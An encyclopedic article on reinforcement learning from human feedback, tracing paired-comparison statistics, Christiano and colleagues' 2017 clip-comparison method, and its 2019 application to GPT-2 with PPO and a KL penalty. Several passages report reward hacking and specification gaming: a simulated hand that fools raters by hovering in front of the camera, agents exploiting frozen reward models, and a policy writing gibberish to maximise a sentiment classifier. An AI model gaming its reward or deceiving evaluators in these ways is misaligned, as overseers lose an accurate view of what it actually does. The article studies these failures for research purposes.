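# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and preference-based alignment of language models

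## Language models, rewards and the statistics of choosing between two things

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Usually, a person called a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers gather many of these choices into a preference dataset, which contains prompts, two or more responses to each, and a record of which response the rater chose. They train a network called the reward model on this dataset to give each response a single number, then adjust the language model until its responses score highly. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model.

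Both methods start from recorded choices. A network can reproduce those choices very well even if the people who made them want something else. How much the choices and the wants can differ depends on what one assumes about how people choose, and most of those assumptions are older than computers.

### The basic terms

A language model is a probability distribution over text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a longer stretch is the product of the probabilities at each step. If "Paris" has probability 0.9 after "The capital of France is", and a full stop has probability 0.8 after "Paris", the two-token ending has probability 0.72.

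In pretraining, developers run a very large body of text through the network and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. The resulting model continues text plausibly, but not necessarily helpfully. For example, a plausible continuation of "How do I boil an egg?" is three more questions from the same web forum. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further to imitate example answers. Someone writes out how to boil an egg, and the same procedure raises the probability of that answer following the question.

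The other terms come from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, and a reward is a number that scores the outcome. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), applies these terms to text by treating the prompt as the situation and the whole response as the action. The language model is then the policy, written π(y|x), which is the probability of response y given prompt x. If the model gives answers A and B equally often, and A earns a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, the expected reward is 0.5. Reinforcement learning shifts probability towards A, and a policy that gives A nine times in ten has an expected reward of 0.9.

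With nothing to hold it back, training would push A to 100%. That is unwise if the reward is only an estimate, so developers charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, a frozen network that is usually the language model as supervised fine-tuning left it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance moved:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

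Moving from 50/50 to 90/10 gives a KL divergence of 0.37, and moving to 100/0 gives 0.69. The KL penalty is this divergence multiplied by a weight β, and training maximises expected reward minus the penalty. With β set to 1, staying at 50/50 scores 0.50, moving to 90/10 scores 0.53, and moving to 100/0 scores 0.31. A smaller β lets the policy move further from 50/50.

### Why anyone wanted a learned reward

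In chess, the reward is easy to define as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, considered a harder case, a robot that scrambles an egg. Nobody knows how to write that reward as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple substitute often leads to behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person wanted. Demonstrating the task doesn't work either when the robot has many joints and a body very different from ours. But a person who can neither write the reward nor operate the robot can still judge whether it has scrambled the egg.

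The same holds for writing. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a course lecture on RLHF, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different commercial model, and asks which is better. The question has no correct answer, but many people who couldn't write a good poem about a goldfish would quickly have an opinion. Liu and colleagues add that qualities such as tone and politeness rarely have one correct response to imitate, and that good written examples are slow and expensive to collect.

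Choosing between two options is convenient, but each choice carries at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration shows how to do the whole task. Psychologists had already worked on turning many such choices into numerical scores for lifted weights and samples of handwriting.

### Thurstone's scale

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no ready-made scale, such as the greyness of papers or the excellence of children's handwriting. People who compare the same pair twice may give different answers. He therefore assumed that each specimen produces an impression that varies around a typical value from one occasion to the next, and that the observer picks the specimen whose impression is stronger at that moment. The typical values are far apart if one specimen nearly always wins, and almost equal if it wins 55% of the time.

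Thurstone spaced his scale so that the impressions of any one specimen follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. In the simplest of his five cases every specimen has the same spread, which serves as the unit of measurement, and the impressions of the two specimens vary independently. Then

$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{S_1 - S_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where S₁ and S₂ are the typical values and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A distance of one unit corresponds to specimen 1 winning 76% of the time.

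Thurstone called the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct", and its zero point was arbitrary. He assumed that the correlation between the impressions made by the two items was the same for every pair, because otherwise each new pair would add an unknown along with its observation and the problem would have no solution. His law of comparative judgment applied first to a single observer who judges each pair many times. Extending it to a group of people who each judge once required another assumption, which Thurstone thought safe "if the group is not split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against some element of the specimen. Preference datasets for language models nearly always contain judgments from a group rather than repeated judgments from one person.

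Thurstone soon extended the method from sensations to likes and dislikes. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, he applied it to people's preferences among nationalities and called this a rather severe test of the law.

### Bradley and Terry's formula

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, and Bradley's interest came from food. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, explains that tasters judge more easily when they have few samples in front of them, since the senses tire, and that flavour has no natural measuring scale. The model gives each item a positive number w, its worth, and sets the chance that A beats B at A's share of the two worths. Writing each worth as the exponential of a score s turns this into the form used in RLHF:

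$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{w_A}{w_A + w_B} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give each item a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring item a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same model for chess players in 1929. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' points gives an estimate of who will win. Bradley reports that his curve and Thurstone's give very similar results in practice.

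The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 2 and 1 predict the same choices as scores of 102 and 101, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them. Bradley fixed the scale by making the worths add up to 1, and reward-model builders often shift their scores to an average of zero. Language-model datasets leave even more freedom because raters compare answers to the same prompt, so one can add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any prediction. A high score is therefore no evidence that an answer is good in absolute terms, since a comparison has a winner even when both answers are terrible. This ambiguity is the mildest of the obstacles to recovering a reward from choices.

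### Fitting the scores

Maximum likelihood means picking the scores under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. Say A beat B in 73 comparisons out of 100. For a gap d between their scores, the logarithm of the probability of that record is

$$73 \log \sigma(d) + 27 \log \sigma(-d)$$

where σ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives −69.3, a gap of 1 gives −58.3 and a gap of 2 gives −66.7. The peak is at log(73/27), or about 0.99. If A had won all 100 there would be no peak: a larger gap would always fit a little better, and the estimate would run off to infinity. Bradley discusses this case and regards it as rare in taste tests. It is far less rare when each pair of answers gets one judgement from one rater.

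A reward model follows the same recipe with a network in place of a table of scores. Liu and colleagues write the problem as a search for the function r that maximises the average of

$$\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

over the dataset, where y_w is the response the rater chose and y_l is the other one. Because r is a function of the text, it also gives scores to responses that no rater has ever seen. This is what makes it useful for training, and it is also where it can go wrong without anyone noticing.

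Bradley works through an older, smaller example, a taste test of four versions of a product with 372 comparisons in all. The second version beat the first in 112 of 140 trials, and the fitted worths of the four versions are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. Nobody had compared the third version with the fourth, but the fitted model still predicts that the third would win about 62% of the time. This prediction assumes that one number per item is enough, an assumption that can be tested and that passed in this dataset. Bradley found that it usually passed with food, and that when it failed, one of the items often had a characteristic the others lacked, which seemed to sway the comparisons involving that item.

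In his other example, two judges compared pork roasts from pigs on three diets, and each diet came up in ten comparisons per judge. The first judge chose the first diet once, while the second chose it seven times. The pooled totals for the three diets are 8, 12 and 10, and a test on them finds no significant difference. Both judges may have had definite preferences, but the pooled scores don't reflect either judge's choices.

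### Luce, McFadden and what the randomness means

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce extended the idea in 1959 from pairs to choices among any number of options. In Luce's rule, each option has a positive value, and the probability of choosing an option is its value divided by the sum of the values of all the available options. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Luce meant the rule as a theory of how an individual chooses and, like Thurstone, treated that choice as inherently random.

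The economist Daniel McFadden had a more practical aim, to forecast how people would travel. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) explains that he treated each person's choice as deterministic and attributed the randomness to the analyst's ignorance. In this random utility model, a person's utility for an option is u = v + e. Here v depends on things the analyst can observe, such as income, and e covers everything else. The person takes the option with the highest u. If the e terms are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities have exactly Luce's form.

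The same formula therefore has two readings. If an answer wins 73% of its comparisons, the psychologists' reading is that a typical rater wavers and chooses it about three times in four. On McFadden's reading, 73% of raters may firmly prefer it while 27% just as firmly prefer the other, and neither group is mistaken. A dataset with one judgement per pair is equally consistent with both readings. They call for different behaviour from a chat assistant, because in the second case an assistant that always gives the winning answer would consistently give more than a quarter of users the one they like less.

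McFadden's best-known forecast also shows that a choice model can predict accurately while misjudging how people behave. In Access Magazine, he recalls estimating that the San Francisco area's BART railway, which had not yet opened, would carry 6.3% of trips to work. The official forecast was about 15%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. But McFadden says his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons" because it had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus.

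### Learning from preferences before 2017

Researchers in robotics already had one way to obtain a reward without writing it by hand. Inverse reinforcement learning takes demonstrations of a task and infers a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour scores higher than the alternatives. An ordinary learning algorithm can then train on that reward. The method needs somebody who can do the task, and around 2011 several groups began to look for methods that required less of people.

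Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), used a simulated expert, a program that already had a good policy, to compare two short runs from the same starting state and pick the one closer to the intended behaviour. Their algorithm kept a probability distribution over what the expert's policy might be and updated it after every answer. It also chose which pairs to ask about, looking for those whose answers would change the distribution the most. On Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, 50 questions chosen this way did as well as more than 500 random ones. On two of the other three tasks, choosing questions this way made little difference.

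Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) designed *APRIL* with swarm robotics in mind, where the goal is set for the whole swarm and nobody can say what reward a single robot should get. Their expert watched one whole run at a time and said whether it improved on the best so far. On Mountain Car and a simulated cancer-treatment problem, their method matched inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 such answers. Inverse reinforcement learning needed only seven rounds on Mountain Car and two on the cancer problem, but it started with an expert demonstration. In these experiments too, a program stood in for the expert.

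Two years later Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, allowed for a user who makes mistakes. In their model the user never errs when two behaviours differ in value by more than some threshold, and below it errs more often as the difference shrinks towards zero. Simulated users made more errors when the program underestimated their competence, because it learned more slowly and so kept presenting pairs of poor behaviours that were hard to tell apart. The group also trained Nao, a 58-centimetre humanoid robot, to reach a target pose such as a raised hand, which took 10 interactions in the simpler version of the task and 24 in the harder one.

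Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, sort this early work by what it learns. Wilson's group learned a policy directly, while the 2014 system learned a reward. The rewards were simple. In *APRIL*, the value of a run was a weighted sum of the time the robot spent in each of a set of sensor states, so a couple of dozen answers could determine the weights well enough. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the continuous tasks in the two Akrour papers had four degrees of freedom, compared with dozens for the simulated robots they wanted to train.

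## Learning a reward from human comparisons of short clips, 2017

Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to train neural networks on tasks that take hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could watch. They had raters judge a small sample of the behaviour and used the reward model to score the rest. The raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the interactions between the agent (the program that plays the game or moves the robot) and its environment.

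### Three processes at once

The method trains the policy and the reward model at the same time, using three processes that run without waiting for one another. The first runs the policy in the simulator and uses a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to adjust it to earn more from the reward model. The second cuts pairs of short clips from this behaviour and sends them to a rater to compare. The third trains the reward model on the comparisons collected so far. The reward model scores each action together with what the agent observed when taking it. Because the reward changes while the policy is learning, the team chose reinforcement learning algorithms that can handle this.

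Each clip lasted one to two seconds. The rater could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the software discarded "can't tell" answers. Raters spent three to five seconds on an average pair. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. Cutting clips below a second or two saved raters hardly any time, because they still needed a moment to understand what was happening.

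### From scores to predictions

The reward model scores single moments, whereas raters compare whole clips. The team therefore added up the scores within each clip and put the two totals, R₁ and R₂, into the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the rater picks the first clip with probability P = σ(R₁ − R₂). As the gap between the totals grows, the formula takes the chance of a wrong answer towards zero, but people sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. The team assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the prediction to

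$$P' = 0.9P + 0.05$$

and lowers the figure for a gap of 1 from 73% to 71%. The correction matters much more when one clip is far better. With a gap of 10, the plain formula gives the worse clip about one chance in 22,000, while the corrected formula gives it one in 20. Without the correction, a single slip of the finger could pull the scores a long way out of place.

The reward model trains by minimising the cross-entropy loss

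$$-\sum \big[\mu_1 \log P' + \mu_2 \log (1 - P')\big]$$

where the sum runs over all comparisons. The pair (μ₁, μ₂) is (1, 0) if the rater chose the first clip, (0, 1) if the rater chose the second, and (½, ½) for a tie. When the first clip leads by 1, the loss is 0.35 if the rater chose it and 1.23 if the rater chose the other.

Many different reward functions can fit a few hundred comparisons, so the team trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own random resample of the data, and averaged their outputs after putting them on a common scale. The ensemble also helped choose which pairs of clips to show raters. The software drew about ten candidate pairs for every one sent to a rater and kept those on which the three models' predictions differed most. A pair was a good candidate if the models gave the first clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred, but not if all three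 gave it 50%, because the predictions then already matched in rating the clips about equally good.

### Robots, games and a backflip

Most of the experiments used standard benchmarks that come with a programmed reward, such as a game's score. The researchers hid this reward from the agent and used it to grade the result. They blacked out the score on the screen and removed the signals that mark the end of a game or a robot's fall, since those would have revealed part of the task. For comparison, they also ran the method with synthetic labels from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

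The eight simulated robot tasks included running, swimming and balancing a pole. With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot task, where they did clearly better. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better on average than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward helped by giving credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward later. Differences in the scale of the reward or in a setting that encourages exploration may also explain the result.

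The seven Atari video games were harder, and human raters supplied 5,500 comparisons for each. Training on synthetic labels came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong with only 3,300 comparisons, but never matched it on Space Invaders or Breakout. Training on human labels usually worked about as well as training on synthetic ones, or slightly worse. It beat ordinary reinforcement learning on the driving game Enduro, where an agent rarely passes another car by trial and error, because raters gave credit for any progress towards passing one.

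In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues think the short clips may have been too confusing to judge. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout.

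The team then tried behaviours for which no reward existed. A one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800, and a car in Enduro learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated practice, and that a reward the team spent two hours writing by hand produced a much less elegant flip.

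Each curve for human labels shows a single run, while the curves for synthetic labels average three or five runs. The researchers themselves were the raters for two of the eight robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, and for all three new behaviours. The backflip had no score, so the evidence for it is a video.

A single run is weak evidence of how often a method works. Rahtz (2018), in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, describes spending about eight months on a reimplementation. Near the end, he reran three copies of a job that had succeeded on the simplest task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, and only one worked. He did eventually train agents to play Pong from synthetic labels and to keep level with other cars in Enduro from human labels. But chance could explain the failure on Qbert and some of the successes.

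### Removing parts of the method

Christiano and colleagues also tested the method with synthetic labels, changing one component at a time. Choosing questions by disagreement was a crude approach that did worse than choosing at random on some tasks. Training on single frames did much worse than training on clips for the same number of comparisons.

In one variation, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, where each player tries to hit the ball past the other's paddle, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but never learned to score. They kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of hits. The early clips came from a policy that played badly, so they contained little information about the situations a better player reaches. Leike, Martic and Legg explain that the reward model's predictions are unreliable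 there, and that if the predicted reward is too high, the agent learns to seek out those situations. When raters keep comparing clips during training, they can see the endless rallies and rate them lower. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback has to be collected throughout training, not just at the start.

The researchers also tried training the reward model to predict each clip's true total reward instead of the results of comparisons. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because rewards there vary widely in size, which makes them hard to predict accurately. On the Atari games, where rewards had been reduced to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better. A program supplied both the comparisons and the scores, so the experiment didn't test which one people give more reliably. The researchers chose comparisons mainly because,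 in their experience, people compare clips much more consistently than they score them.

### Preferences "generated by" a reward

Christiano and colleagues define what it would mean for the method to succeed. They say that a reward function r generates a person's preferences if the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 whenever r gives clip 1 the higher total:

$$\sum_t r(o^1_t, a^1_t) > \sum_t r(o^2_t, a^2_t) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{clip 1} \succ \text{clip 2}$$

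Here o and a are the observation and action at each step. If r generates the person's preferences, they write, the agent should earn a high total reward according to r.

The method assumes that such an r exists for human raters, but this isn't guaranteed. It does exist for the synthetic labels, because the program that produces them adds up the true reward in each clip and picks the clip with the larger total. The definition requires a rater's choices to be consistent from one pair to the next, and it ignores what might happen after the clip ends. Some later researchers argue that raters instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best play available.

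The assumption can easily fail under the team's own instructions. For Hopper, they told raters to prefer the robot that moved further to the right and, if the two were "roughly tied", the one that was higher up. Suppose a rater treats any difference of up to 1 unit as a rough tie. Clip A moves 3 units and reaches a height of 1, clip B moves 2 and reaches 2, and clip C moves 1 and reaches 3. The rater prefers B to A and C to B because the preferred clip is higher each time, but prefers A to C because A moved 2 units further. Only reward functions that give the clips equal totals are compatible with all three choices. The reward model would then predict a 50% chance of either choice in each pair, even though this rater would answer the same way every time.

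The Hopper robot still learned to hop, so a few such circular preferences do little harm when most pairs have a clear winner. But good benchmark performance doesn't show that the rater's choices came from a reward function.

### The raters knew the goal

OpenAI said the algorithm can infer what humans want from being told which of two behaviours is better, but in the experiments the raters applied goals already chosen for them. The instructions asked raters to "select the one in which better things happen" and then listed what counted as better for each task. In BeamRider, shooting enemy ships was good and getting shot was very bad. In Pong, the ball should go past the opponent's orange paddle and not past the green one. Raters for the Atari tasks also had to play the game for five minutes before they started rating.

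For Reacher, a robot arm that has to touch a target, raters were instructed to favor a clip in which the arm stayed at a medium distance throughout over one in which it was near the target half the time and far from it the other half. For Ant, the instructions made standing upright the top priority, which Christiano and colleagues believe is why human labels beat synthetic ones on that task.

The researchers described each goal to the raters in a sentence or two, and the raters conveyed it to the agent through hundreds or thousands of choices between clips. The experiments measured how well the agent learned that goal. This was a sensible first test, since nobody can grade the result without knowing the right answer. Learning a goal this way is also useful, because the researchers could describe a backflip in words but struggled to write it as code. But the experiments did not test whether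 the method could find out what people want when neither they nor the researchers have written it down. The raters did not need to consult their own wishes, so even someone who hated Pong could have labelled its clips correctly.

The standard robot tasks penalize large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Raters can't see torques in a video, so the researchers also removed this penalty from the true reward. This made the true reward a fair target for comparison with human labels, but it meant the experiments couldn't show what happens when raters can't see something important.

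### The hand that seemed to hold a ball

OpenAI's post describes a grasping task, not one of the paper's eight tasks, in which a robot placed its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the object. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the same case as a simulated hand that learned to fool the rater, and gives it as an example of how the human feedback itself can make a reward model inaccurate.

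In the endless Pong rally, the reward model lacked comparisons of the right situations, and more comparisons would have corrected it. In the grasping task, more comparisons from the same camera angle would have made the problem worse. The raters wanted the robot to hold the ball, but they could judge only by appearance, so they chose clips in which the hovering hand seemed to hold it. A reward model that predicted these choices perfectly would have rewarded the hovering. OpenAI solved the problem without changing the learning algorithm, by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that raters could judge depth.

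### Demonstrations, frozen rewards and helpful raters

Most clips from an untrained agent show nothing worth comparing. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) therefore first trained the agent to imitate recordings of an expert playing the game, then added up to 6,800 comparisons per game. Comparisons alone had failed in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare, and in Private Eye. With demonstrations and about 1,000 comparisons, the agent beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. The group dropped the ensemble because choosing comparisons by its disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random and slowed training.

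They also tested whether a finished reward model could train a new agent without further updates. They froze the reward model from the best run on each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse than the original. It found behaviour that the reward model scored highly, so its predicted reward rose while its game score collapsed. During ordinary training, raters could have marked this behaviour down as soon as it became common.

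McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, later studied the problem on a simulated running robot. They varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons but kept the number of comparisons fixed. More training improved the original agent but made new agents trained on the frozen reward worse, so the original agent's good behaviour is weak evidence that the reward model has captured the task. Human inconsistency can't be the cause, because the labels came from a program that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The group suspects that a skilled agent fills the dataset with good behaviour, so the reward model learns little about the clumsy behaviour that a beginner has to improve on.

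Most of the Atari labels in the 2018 experiments were synthetic too, but Ibarz and colleagues also hired raters with no experience of reinforcement learning. Agents trained on the raters' labels did better than agents trained on synthetic labels in BeamRider, about as well in most other games, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The raters gave the wrong answer 5% to 10% of the time. The assumption that 10% of answers are random implies an error rate of about 5%, since half of the random answers will be right by chance. When the researchers added errors to the synthetic labels at the raters' rates, performance fell badly only in Montezuma's Revenge, so accidental errors can't explain the worse results in Breakout and Pong.

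The raters in those two games had cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. Under the reward learned from their choices, the agent could sometimes do better by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, the raters marked down clips in which the character died, which the game's score doesn't punish, and the agent became passive. Giving credit for progress had helped in Enduro, where moving towards the next car usually leads to passing it. A rater who watches 1.7 seconds of play can't easily tell whether giving such credit will help or hurt in another game.

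### Reward modelling as a research programme

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed extending the method from games to work such as software engineering or running a business in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. In their approach, the reward model learns what to achieve and the policy learns how to achieve it. Developers can then inspect the reward model separately and use it later to train a more capable agent, although the experiments with frozen rewards suggest that such reuse is risky.

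Their proposal assumes that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, since most people manage to learn what others want, and that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. They also write that unlimited data "from the right distribution", together with a large enough model, would be sufficient to learn the correct reward function. This holds only if the answers come from people who can tell good results from bad ones. The raters who watched the hovering hand could not, and they would have kept giving the wrong answer however many comparisons they made.

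Leike and colleagues recognise that people can't directly judge some results, such as machine code or the design of a corporate network. They propose recursive reward modelling, in which people use agents they can already supervise to help them supervise the next agent. To train an agent that writes fantasy novels, for example, the user would rely on other agents to summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier to judge than a whole novel, so the user could first train the helpers by ordinary reward modelling. If the helpers overlook some aspect of the novel, the writing agent may take that aspect in any direction. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small mistakes by the helpers would grow from one round to the next.

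They also set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow and considered one agent with one user. In the Atari experiments of 2017, however, several raters had sometimes labelled the same run, and Christiano and colleagues listed inconsistency between raters as a possible reason why human labels did worse than synthetic ones.

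## Applying the method to a language model, 2019

In 2017, raters judged clips a second or two long, and the researchers could describe most of the goals in a sentence or two. Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on four tasks. Two tasks were to continue passages from books, one cheerfully and the other with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and posts from Reddit, where writers often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read).

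Researchers were already training summarisers by reinforcement learning, but usually with automatic scores as the reward. The most common, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared ROUGE with people's ratings of 2,500 news summaries and found a correlation of only about 0.3. More than half of the summaries with good ROUGE scores did not get high ratings from readers. Böhm's group, working at the same time as OpenAI's, also learned the reward from human judgements.

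### Choosing the best of four

Ziegler and colleagues showed raters four responses to each prompt and asked for the best one. Much of the work lies in reading the article, so a rater who has read it may as well compare four summaries as two. A choice among four also carries up to two bits of information, against one bit for a choice between two. To turn these choices into scores, the team fitted the reward model by maximum likelihood as before, with Luce's rule in place of the Bradley–Terry formula:

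$$P(\text{rater picks } y_b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

If the four responses score 2, 1, 0 and 0, the rule puts their chances of being the rater's choice at 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%.

An earlier version of the project asked for ratings from 1 to 10. Good raters often used the scale differently from one another, many scores clustered at values such as 7 and 8, and raters shifted their standards as the model's output changed during training.

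The reward model started as a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, so it could already process language and only had to learn which texts the raters preferred. The team trained it on each choice only once, to keep it from memorising a small dataset, and rescaled its output so that the original model's responses averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1. They also tried to make the reward model and the policy share one network, but they had at most 60,000 choices to train the reward model and two million responses to train the policy, and they couldn't keep both working well.

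### Proximal policy optimisation

The team trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). In each round, the policy writes a batch of responses and the reward model scores them. A separate output of the policy network predicts how much reward to expect at each point in the text. PPO then raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than predicted and lowers the probability of those that led to less.

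Ziegler and colleagues went through each batch four times before generating a new one. Reusing a batch saves work, but the policy changes with every adjustment while the batch still reflects the old policy, and simple methods then tend to change the policy so much that it gets worse. PPO prevents this by limiting the gain from changing a token's probability. In the setting that worked best for Schulman and colleagues, the gain stops growing once the probability has moved 20% in the desired direction. For example, if a token had a probability of 0.10 when the batch was generated and led to a better result than expected, raising its probability above 0.12 brings no further gain in that round. On seven simulated robot tasks, where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1, this limit raised the average score from −0.39 to 0.82.

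The limit applies only within a round, so small steps over thousands of rounds can still move a language model far from ordinary English. Ziegler and colleagues therefore also penalized the policy for its total distance from the initial model.

### The KL penalty at work

The policy did not receive the reward model's score r directly. It received

$$R = r(x,y) - \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

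where π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. Suppose a response scores 2, β is 0.1, and training has made the response 20 times likelier than it was under the reference model. The two logarithms then differ by the logarithm of 20, which is about 3, so the penalty is 0.3 and the policy receives about 1.7. If training had made the same response 20 times less likely, the policy would have received 2.3. Averaged over everything the policy writes, the cost is β times the KL divergence.

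In practice, the software applies the penalty at each token and adds the reward model's score at the end of the response, as Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) explains, based on OpenAI's code. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the usual arrangement.

Runs with the same β could end at different distances from the reference model. For the two style tasks, the team therefore adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, 10 for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text. A divergence of 10 means that a typical continuation is about 22,000 times more likely than under the reference model. Since a continuation has 24 tokens, each token is about 1.5 times more likely on average.

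The idea came from work on generating music. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues trained a network to write melodies, then rewarded it for following rules of music theory and penalised it for moving away from a frozen copy of itself. They did both because hand-written rewards often can't be fully trusted, and neither can the data alone. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied the approach to conversation in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019).

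Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty for three purposes. It keeps the policy's output varied, because a policy that always gives the same response is far from a reference model that gives many. It also keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In the style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task definition, because raters judged only style and the team relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic.

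To see what happens without the penalty, the researchers replaced the raters with a classifier trained to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. A policy trained with no penalty wrote "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" whatever the passage was about, and the classifier gave such text a 99.97% probability of being positive. Adding a separate reward for variety only produced more varied gibberish, such as "Love this ride instantly tightly", which shows that encouraging variety, one of the penalty's three functions, was not what kept the text readable.

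The classifier was trained on reviews that people wrote, so it had not learned how to score a string of happy adverbs. The penalty keeps the policy away from such text but doesn't correct the classifier's score for it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" for this reason, and notes that some recent reasoning models are trained without it. However, those models' rewards come from fixed rules, and Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes different best practices for such rewards than for RLHF.

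Because the classifier's reward was known exactly, the team could also estimate the best possible result at each distance from the reference model. They used a formula for the ideal policy that DPO later turned into a training method. After two million continuations, the trained policies were still well short of that estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap.

### Two writing styles from 5,000 choices

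The raters were freelancers who worked through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. For the cheerful style, their instructions were to choose the most "positive and happy" continuation and to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative. For the descriptive style, they were to count only physical details. They also studied about 50 comparisons the researchers had already made.

After the model was trained on 5,000 human choices, a majority of three raters preferred its text to the untuned GPT-2's on 88% of passages for cheerfulness and 86% for description. In one passage, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. The untuned model had one of them ask to speak to an officer, while the trained model wrote "The constable stood up and smiled as he saw them".

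The more interesting comparison was with a model trained on the review classifier, with the KL penalty in place. Raters preferred the model trained on human choices on 77% of passages. Positive product reviews evidently differ enough from happy scenes in novels that a few thousand human choices were a better guide for training than the ready-made classifier. More choices brought little further gain. A model trained on 5,000 choices won 48% of the time for cheerfulness and 47% for description against one trained on 20,000.

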